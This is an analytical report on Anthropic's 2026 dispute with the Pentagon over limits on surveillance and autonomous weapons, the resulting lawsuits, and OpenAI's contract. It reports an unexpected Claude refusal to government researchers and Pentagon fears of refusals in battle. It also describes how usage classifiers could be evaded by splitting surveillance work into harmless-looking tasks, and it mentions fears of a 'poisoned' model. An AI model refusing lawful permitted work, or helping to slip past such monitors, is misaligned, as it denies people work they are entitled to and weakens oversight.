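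This is the Pentagon's best practical argument, but it applies much more to the safeguards than to the contract. A contract clause forbidding mass surveillance cannot make a model refuse a request during a battle. Anthropic could in principle have kept the two clauses and supplied a model that did not enforce them, leaving compliance to users. But Anthropic would then have depended even more on the Pentagon to report its own breaches.

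Michael also argued that a supplier could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). But nearly all of Anthropic's military work already fit that description. The argument is stronger for the Pentagon's weapons makers, because they would have to check whether each project using Claude fell within Anthropic's terms.

### Anthropic's case

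Anthropic gave separate reasons for its two limits. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable for them. Amodei told CBS News that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved technically. An autonomous weapon with this defect might fire on civilians or its own side, and it would lack a trained soldier's judgment in unclear situations. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, and says it did not accept.

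Amodei was also concerned about oversight. A government that gives its army an unlawful order needs soldiers willing to carry it out. He pointed out that a large force of drones needs no soldiers to decide whom to shoot at, and he wanted a discussion of who would oversee such a force before anyone built it. Better models would not resolve this concern and could make it worse, because a drone that follows every order will also carry out bad orders.

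On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government may buy certain records without a warrant. This used to matter less because no agency had the staff to read them all, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The Pentagon answered that federal law already bars it from mass surveillance of Americans. If that law does not cover purchased data, as Amodei maintains, the Pentagon could obey it and still conduct the surveillance he feared. Under an "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic would have had no contractual ground to object.

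The two reasons call for different kinds of expertise. Whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon is partly a technical matter, and Amodei had grounds to say in CBS News' *AI executive Dario Amodei on the red lines Anthropic would not cross* that his company was "a good judge" of what its models could do reliably. Tests could prove him wrong, and better models could make the limit unnecessary. How far a government should watch its citizens is a political question, and an AI company has no special expertise in it. Amodei partly accepted this, saying that Congress should probably decide in the long run but that it moved slowly. His argument therefore supports letting Anthropic set a temporary limit more than a permanent one, especially if Congress considers the matter and chooses a looser rule.

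He also appealed to free enterprise, which lets companies offer different products based on different principles. This argument doesn't require a company to have special knowledge or a public mandate. A company that may turn a customer away can usually also offer only part of what the customer wants. The argument supports Anthropic's right to refuse, but it gives the company no say over what the Pentagon does with another supplier's model.

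Both sides argued from the fact that the limits had rarely mattered. Amodei knew of no mission they had affected, so he argued that keeping them would barely hinder the Pentagon. The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither use and that existing rules already covered both, so Anthropic would lose nothing by dropping the limits. But the dispute was mostly about future conduct. The Pentagon wanted to keep its options open as China's capabilities grew, and Anthropic wanted a promise that would still hold if policy changed. The January memo gave Anthropic some reason to want one, since a board that can waive non-statutory requirements could presumably waive some of the internal rules the Pentagon asked the company to rely on.

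### What each side stood to lose

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over its full term, or about 1.4 per cent of one year's revenue at the February rate. The designation threatened much larger losses. Anthropic says that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, Adevărul reports. No court has confirmed that estimate, and Anthropic has a reason to make its losses look large because it is suing.

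Suppose that blacklisting would cost Anthropic $2 billion, the lowest figure that "billions" can mean, and that replacing Claude would cost the Pentagon the equivalent of $1 billion, a figure invented for this example. Under the bargaining formula, the threat would be worth $500 million to the Pentagon, which is half the difference between the two costs and two and a half times the contract's ceiling. On money alone, Anthropic should have accepted the new terms.

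Anthropic refused partly because money could not settle the dispute. The formula assumes that the parties can divide the gains freely, so one side can compensate the other for a concession. But the Pentagon wanted a particular clause, which it had made standard for all suppliers. If accepting that clause would have done Anthropic the equivalent of $3 billion in harm, through departing staff, lost trust and the violation of its founders' convictions, then losing $2 billion was the better choice. The threat might also fail. If there was an even chance that the courts would block the designation, the expected loss from refusing would be $1 billion. Anthropic also had to consider what the Pentagon might demand next if a threat worked the first time.

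Amodei said that uniformed officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months or longer. Anthropic could have tried to use this as leverage by threatening to withdraw the model at once, but Amodei promised not to do so, and on 5 March he offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition, with engineers to support it. The promise protected soldiers from the sudden loss of service that Ukrainian troops reportedly suffered near Kherson. It also made it easier for the Pentagon to carry out its own threat, because the military could punish the company and keep using its model in the meantime.

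A company threatened with a financial loss can still leave the talks and accept the consequences, but the threat to use the Defense Production Act put that option at risk. If the government compelled Anthropic to supply its product anyway, the two sides could negotiate only how it would comply. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won’t give US military unconditional AI use* (2026) described the threat as compliance under emergency federal powers. It is uncertain how far the Act would have reached, because ordering a company to deliver an existing product sooner is different from ordering it to remove that product's safeguards.

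Amodei called this threat and the supply-chain designation "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that its maker was a danger to it. The two beliefs can be consistent, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the distrust matters more as the dependence grows. The remedies are harder to reconcile, because the Act would have forced Claude into the Pentagon's systems, while the designation was a reason to remove it. In February, Michael had described Anthropic as one of America's "national champions" in AI and hoped it would keep working with the military if it dropped its restrictions. This suggests that, at least until the talks failed, he thought the problem was the company's terms rather than hostile intent. The government chose to exclude Claude rather than use the Act, but then kept using it through months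 of war.

### The removal of Claude

Hegseth's six-month deadline passed in late August with Claude still in use. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The department gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

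Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Some described it as embedded in Maven, which conflicts with Michael's account unless they meant an earlier period. Michael was also less categorical in November. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refused to do. That answer does not rule out other uses, though he may have been speaking loosely.

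The removal took about seven months from Hegseth's order, within the range that officers had given Amodei for the setback, although this doesn't mean that capability was lost for all seven months. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems were "not just plug and play". Michael said that the change had gone well, and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with Claude. He blamed the difference on tools missing from the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, where he could not build AI agents or connect a model to his email, so his comparison is little evidence of which model is better.

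Michael now wants several companies' models available to the military, because the leading model changes so often. Having several suppliers will also make it easier for the Pentagon to drop any one of them, so a company that insists on a limit will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February, when its model was the only one on the classified networks.

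## The lawsuits over Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts on 9 March 2026, five days after receiving formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. It needed two courts because Hegseth had signed two designations on the same day, each under a different law. Anthropic won in California in August and lost in Washington in September, partly because the two laws are worded differently. The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted and how much evidence it needed.

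### Two laws on supply-chain risk

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2011. Congress worried that a global electronics industry had left the Pentagon open to attacks on its networks, so it let the defense secretary keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agencies across the executive branch a similar power. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the newer law go directly to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic filed its other claims in an ordinary trial court.

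| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | Executive agencies |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Covered information-technology products |
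| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, Hegseth had to find that national security required the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The laws differ mainly in how they define the risk. One refers to acts by "an adversary" and the other to acts by "any person", which also covers a loyal American supplier. Their lists of acts also end with different verbs, "subvert" and "manipulate". Subverting a system means working against its owner, but a person can manipulate a product with good or bad intentions.

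### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her preliminary injunction covered Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's order to military contractors and the designation under the older law. At that stage she had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. She found for the company on nearly every claim in her final ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled without a trial because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered.

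The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech on a public matter. The government argued that Anthropic had merely negotiated a contract, which involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had publicly discussed how far the state should use AI in surveillance and weapons, and such speech stays protected even when the subject also comes up in a negotiation. She relied mainly on the officials' own words to assess their motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the memo that justified the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

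The government also argued that it would have excluded Anthropic even if the company had not publicized its refusal. Lin thought the history contradicted this. Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. No official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. If that was the fear, Lin reasoned, accepting the new terms would not have protected the company, so its refusal alone could not explain the designation.

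Courts give the government more latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors than over the general public's, because an employer or customer has work to get done. Lin held that the government had gone beyond the role of a customer by trying to cut Anthropic off from private companies and make an example of it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

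Some of the evidence on motive favours the government. Hegseth threatened the designation at a meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied the threat to whether Anthropic would accept the new term. Amodei had already published an essay on AI and state power, and newspapers were covering the talks, so Lin's explanation remains possible. But when an official threatens a company over a contract term and acts after the company rejects it, the rejection is presumably at least part of the reason. Hegseth also called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the meeting and did not suggest that Claude was insecure, which is consistent with a dispute over terms and hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

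Lin's second ground was due process. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give notice and hear objections before it takes away a protected interest, unless it has an urgent reason to act first. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement, but Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal contracts. It did not learn the factual basis for the designation until it sued.

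Earlier notice might have changed the result, because Michael's memo misdescribed how Claude works. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute, the company cannot access or alter a model once it is on Pentagon systems. Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before approving. Michael repeated the claim that Anthropic could disable the model in a declaration to the court on 17 March, but left it out of another a week later. The government then argued that a future model might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that this risk did not justify skipping a hearing, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

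She also ruled that the designation was unlawful under the statute and the rules for agency decisions. Courts generally judge an agency's decision on the record it had at the time. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, three days after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation and a day before he signed it. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganisation. The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none.

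Lin thought the designation would have failed even if the procedure had been perfect. She read the older law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking hard questions or holding out for contract terms. If it did, she wrote, the secretary could designate any company he found "too arrogant or difficult" to trust.

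Lin's March injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers, and in August she confirmed that it could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he lacked all authority to issue such an order. She condemned his order as retaliation but did not decide whether a president may ever tell every agency to drop a supplier.

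The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic. Yet before Lin blocked the order, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts about the government's measures, and defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude. An official can therefore weaken a company's alternatives to a deal with a threat he has no power to carry out, at least until a court rules against him.

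Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic would not remove all of the uncertainty, because Claude could still be part of products that other contractors supply, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System.

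This is the best reason for doing more than refusing to buy, and the government put it to Lin. She answered that Michael had never mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary contracting rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. The omission matters because the case is about the agency's record. Her second answer is weaker, because the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and the ordinary version of Claude may well be one.

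### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover. They weighed this against the prospect of "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but they called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That description anticipated their later view of the government's motive.

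On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, the appeals court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Their questions in May had suggested this split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worrying that it "might not work in ways the government wants". Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

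Katsas decided the main question on the word "manipulate", holding that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. He read the newer law as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also thought his ruling was compatible with Lin's, because the word "adversary" in the older law implies hostility, while "any person" in the newer one does not.

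On this reading, many suppliers could qualify for exclusion. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons, which counts as manipulating their products in Katsas's sense. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for this breadth and for the uncertainty it creates for contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with government operations. An agency must still find that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure would be enough. But judges tend to defer to agencies on these findings, so in practice the agency has most of the discretion.

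Henderson read the newer law as requiring the same malicious intent as the older one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The text partly supports her, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it. "Extract data" fits her reading less well, because people also extract data for innocent reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition, and that the majority found it did not uniformly imply bad intent in either place.

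### The evidence that Claude was unreliable

According to Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not require proof that Claude would fail in combat. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear of a refusal during an operation, citing a time when Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. It also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

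Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff were using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 instead of the version for national-security work. Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. It is unclear from the record whether the Anthropic executive who had "questioned" the operation to a software vendor doubted its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

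The CDC episode shows that Anthropic's training can produce refusals that a government customer doesn't expect. But it provides little evidence of how often the version on classified networks would refuse a lawful military request, which is what a commander would need to know. The government had also conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Rao's worry about opacity applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

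According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude on Pentagon systems, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had treated Pentagon testing as a safeguard against this risk. Testing can catch many unwanted refusals, but it can't cover every request soldiers might make.

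The two courts also described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin found that the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was purely contractual in the Pentagon's version, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically. Katsas focused on refusals that come from training. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model may refuse a request even when its maker cannot monitor its use or intervene.

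### Disagreement over motive and fair procedure

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It agreed that the company had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found no link between the speech and the harm. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential to national security, which the law allows an agency to do.

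The courts seem to have disagreed about motive because Lin examined a wider set of measures than the D.C. Circuit did. The difference between "adversary" and "any person" cannot explain the disagreement, and both courts had Hegseth's hostile post of 27 February before them, since Anthropic's (2026) brief to the D.C. Circuit listed it among the actions the company was challenging. The measures Lin examined included the order to contractors, which had no plausible security purpose. An official who tries to stop a company from selling to anyone who also sells to the military looks more vindictive than one who only removes its software from military systems.

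Other evidence in the California case supports part of each court's view. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as a sign that the supposed danger was a pretext. It is strange to seek a deal with a company two days after calling it an "unacceptable" threat. But the email suggests that the Pentagon still wanted its contract terms, and may have been using the designation to get them. If so, the D.C. Circuit was probably right that the contract was the main motive, and Lin was right that the stated fear of sabotage was not genuine.

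The majority found the procedure adequate because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then gave it a fair chance to object. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March but did not receive Hegseth's full determination until 19 March, after it had sued. Hegseth had declared an "urgent national security interest" in acting at once, but Anthropic pointed out that he also required it to keep supplying Claude during the six-month phase-out. It is hard to see why the Pentagon could keep using Claude for that long but could not wait a few days to hear Anthropic's objections.

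### Rehearing and appeals

The September decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. It did not revive Trump's order to other agencies or Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which Lin's ruling still blocked. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had yet to post a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, a step needed to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that contractors must keep Claude out of some systems even when they do not use them for government work, a requirement that may exceed its powers.

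On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government replied on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts seldom grant such requests.

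Most of the outside briefs filed before the September ruling supported Anthropic. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) filed one for 149 former judges, who argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception. The docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists support from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Former civilian heads of the armed services supported Anthropic too. The docket lists one outside brief for the government, from Thayer.

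In April the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. National Law Review reported on 12 October that there had been no further action in California since Lin made her injunction permanent in August. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a civil judgment, so the report does not show whether the government later appealed.

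Both courts accept that the Pentagon may buy its AI from a company other than Anthropic. Lin called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Katsas and Rao upheld its power to exclude a supplier that rejects its terms. The lawsuits concern the Pentagon's further steps, such as labelling Anthropic a security risk and keeping its product out of other companies' work for the military. No judge has ruled on whether a developer or a government should set the limits on military AI. Even if Anthropic wins before the full court, the Pentagon can still demand "any lawful use" from every supplier and buy only from those that agree.

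## The OpenAI agreement and the other classified contracts

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day the government cut Anthropic off. OpenAI said that its contract protected the two limits Anthropic had insisted on, against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. The clauses that OpenAI published suggest that its limits originally followed existing law and Pentagon policy almost exactly, which would explain why the Pentagon accepted them after punishing Anthropic for demanding limits on the same two uses.

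### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, posted on 28 February 2026, quotes part of the contract. The quoted text lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", with exceptions that are narrower than the three limits as OpenAI summarises them.

The summary rules out any use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract only prohibits using it to direct them independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires a person to approve a particular kind of attack, the clause lets the model direct it. The limit on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only those that already need a person's approval under the same rules. The contract also repeats the testing requirement in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

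Under the contract, any handling of private information for intelligence work will comply with a list of existing rules. These include the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, the National Security Act of 1947, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs wiretapping for intelligence. The list also includes Executive Order 12333, which covers how intelligence agencies operate, and Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The last phrase is unclear, but it seems to mean that the listed rules determine which monitoring is unconstrained. The contract also bars domestic law enforcement uses except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit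 them.

These clauses forbade the Pentagon little or nothing that was otherwise lawful. They resemble the written acknowledgements of existing law that Emil Michael had offered Anthropic. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

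Repeating a law in a contract still has some use. A software supplier usually has no right to sue when an agency unlawfully searches a stranger's records, but it can stop providing the software if the search also breaches its contract with the agency. The clauses gave OpenAI a remedy of its own, even though they added almost no new restrictions.

### If the law or the directive changes

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits. The published clauses do not clearly achieve this. Directive 3000.09 is the only rule the contract cites by its date of issue, 25 January 2023, and it appears in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to whatever law or policy "requires", without a date. The years in the titles of the 1947 and 1978 acts do not exclude later amendments.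 "Applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when the Pentagon uses the system.

Some of these rules can change without Congress. Only Congress can amend FISA, but a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Suppose Pentagon policy required a person to approve a certain type of drone strike, and the department later dropped that requirement. OpenAI's model would still be barred from directing those strikes if the contract preserves the older policy. If the contract follows current policy, the ban would end without an amendment.

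An unpublished clause may settle this in OpenAI's favour. But preserving today's rules would also keep their gaps, and government lawyers would still have a large say in what those rules mean.

### Bought location data under the two wordings

Critics focused on one of those gaps, the personal data that the government can buy. The original contract mentioned only "private information", which did not rule out data from brokers, according to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale. But The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. Her mistake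 mattered because the original clauses relied heavily on existing law.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an internal memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Fortune (2026) reports. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced two additional sentences for the agreement. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon states that it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios saw the same language (*Scoop*, 2026).

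Suppose a military analyst buys the location records of a million phones in the United States and asks the model to find every phone that was at a protest outside an army base and work out where its owner lives. Under the original wording, the Pentagon could argue that records on open sale are not "private information", so the clause does not apply. If they are private, the analysis must comply with the listed laws, but the Pentagon has considered buying such records lawful. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved. The requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose is harder to get around. An analyst who only wanted to identify protesters would not meet it, but one who claimed to be looking for foreign agents among them might.

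Under the amended wording, the Pentagon can no longer argue that purchased data falls outside the clause. Picking out protesters and finding their homes is deliberate tracking of Americans, so the contract forbids it even if the Pentagon's lawyers consider the purchase lawful. The new sentences also do not limit the ban to "mass" surveillance, so they should protect a single person. Of the published clauses, this one most plausibly forbids something the Pentagon believes the law allows.

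The wording is less clear if the analyst instead searches the same records for foreign officers who visited the base, and the model has to examine the movements of thousands of Americans to find them. The Pentagon could say that it deliberately tracked only the foreigners. Intelligence agencies have long defended collecting Americans' data on similar grounds, calling it "incidental". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the reference to intentional surveillance was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even regard compiling dossiers from commercial databases as "surveillance", a word that the published text does not define. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

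The opening reference to applicable laws is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the ban is compatible with those laws, or it may limit the ban to what they already prohibit. If it limits the ban, the amendment would achieve little, but then it would be odd for the Pentagon to mention purchased data at all.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The restriction would presumably exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, the agency in the 2021 case, but not an intelligence officer in an ordinary military command. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" the restriction, but it is not in the two sentences the company quoted. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran.

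### Detecting a breach and responding to it

OpenAI can act on a breach only if it learns of one, and few people at a supplier may see how soldiers and analysts use these models on classified networks. The supplier then has to show that the use broke the contract, which could depend on whether an analyst acted deliberately. Altman told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. Someone inside the Pentagon might notice a breach first, but the former official asked whether even a general could report one without the defense secretary reassigning them.

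OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. That would stop the company from contributing to further breaches, but it would not undo past surveillance, and the Pentagon could continue with another supplier's model. OpenAI would also lose the income and perhaps much more, since the Pentagon had just designated another supplier a security risk after a dispute over terms. In principle a supplier could also sue, but it would have to prove its case largely from classified evidence.

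The deterrent effect of a contractual ban is roughly the customer's expected loss from breaking it. That loss is *p* × *q* × *c*, where *p* is the chance that the supplier discovers the breach, *q* is the chance that it then leaves, and *c* is the customer's loss if it does. With invented values of one in five, one in two and 10 units, the expected loss is 1 unit. A customer that considers only its own gains and losses will risk a breach if it gains more than 1 unit from the forbidden use.

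### Whether software and staff on site enforce more

OpenAI replies that it has safeguards beyond the written ban. It provides the model only through the cloud, so the model runs in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes the model's training and classifiers (programs that check how people use the model). The company says it has "full discretion" over this software and can use it to verify independently that nobody crosses the three limits. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

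Classifiers and staff raise *p*, the chance of discovery in the formula. If they raise it from one in five to three in five, the expected cost of a breach triples to 3 units. A classifier that blocks a request also prevents the breach without anyone having to terminate the contract. By contrast, Anthropic could not see or alter Claude once it was on Pentagon systems. OpenAI therefore has a good argument that its weaker clauses, backed by classifiers and staff, could restrict the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's stronger ones.

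How much a classifier can catch depends on the use. It can probably recognise a direct request to follow a named American. It would have more trouble if an analyst split the work in the protest example into small tasks that each look harmless, such as sorting coordinates, matching times and listing addresses. A classifier also cannot determine from the data alone whether the government has a warrant or a foreign target.

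Cloud-only deployment has a similar weakness as a safeguard against autonomous weapons. OpenAI says that such weapons would require a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to operate without a radio link, so keeping models off edge devices makes some autonomous weapons impractical. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send their coordinates to a connected weapon. If no person intervened, the whole system would select and attack targets autonomously.

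Documents released in September 2026 confirmed that OpenAI had agreed to send staff. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. An amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Their job is to help government employees install and use the system, which puts them in a good position to notice misuse but does not make them inspectors. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which may give OpenAI strong rights to inspect what the military does or hardly any.

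The documents also show that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of the contract called for "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI says the text was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon also calls the text a draft. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the executed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

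It is therefore unclear what OpenAI signed in early February. The Pentagon clearly wanted the phrase, because OpenAI's own denial describes it as language "proposed by the Department". If the phrase had stayed in the contract, it would have conflicted with OpenAI's discretion over its safety software, since a model that almost never refuses offers little protection against a forbidden request.

### The agreements with Google, xAI and others

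In early May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put several companies' technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". DW counted seven companies, but the War Department release now names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list does not name xAI separately because SpaceX had taken it over in February. The eight do different jobs. For example, Nvidia is best known for its chips, while Amazon and Oracle sell computing services that can run other companies' models.

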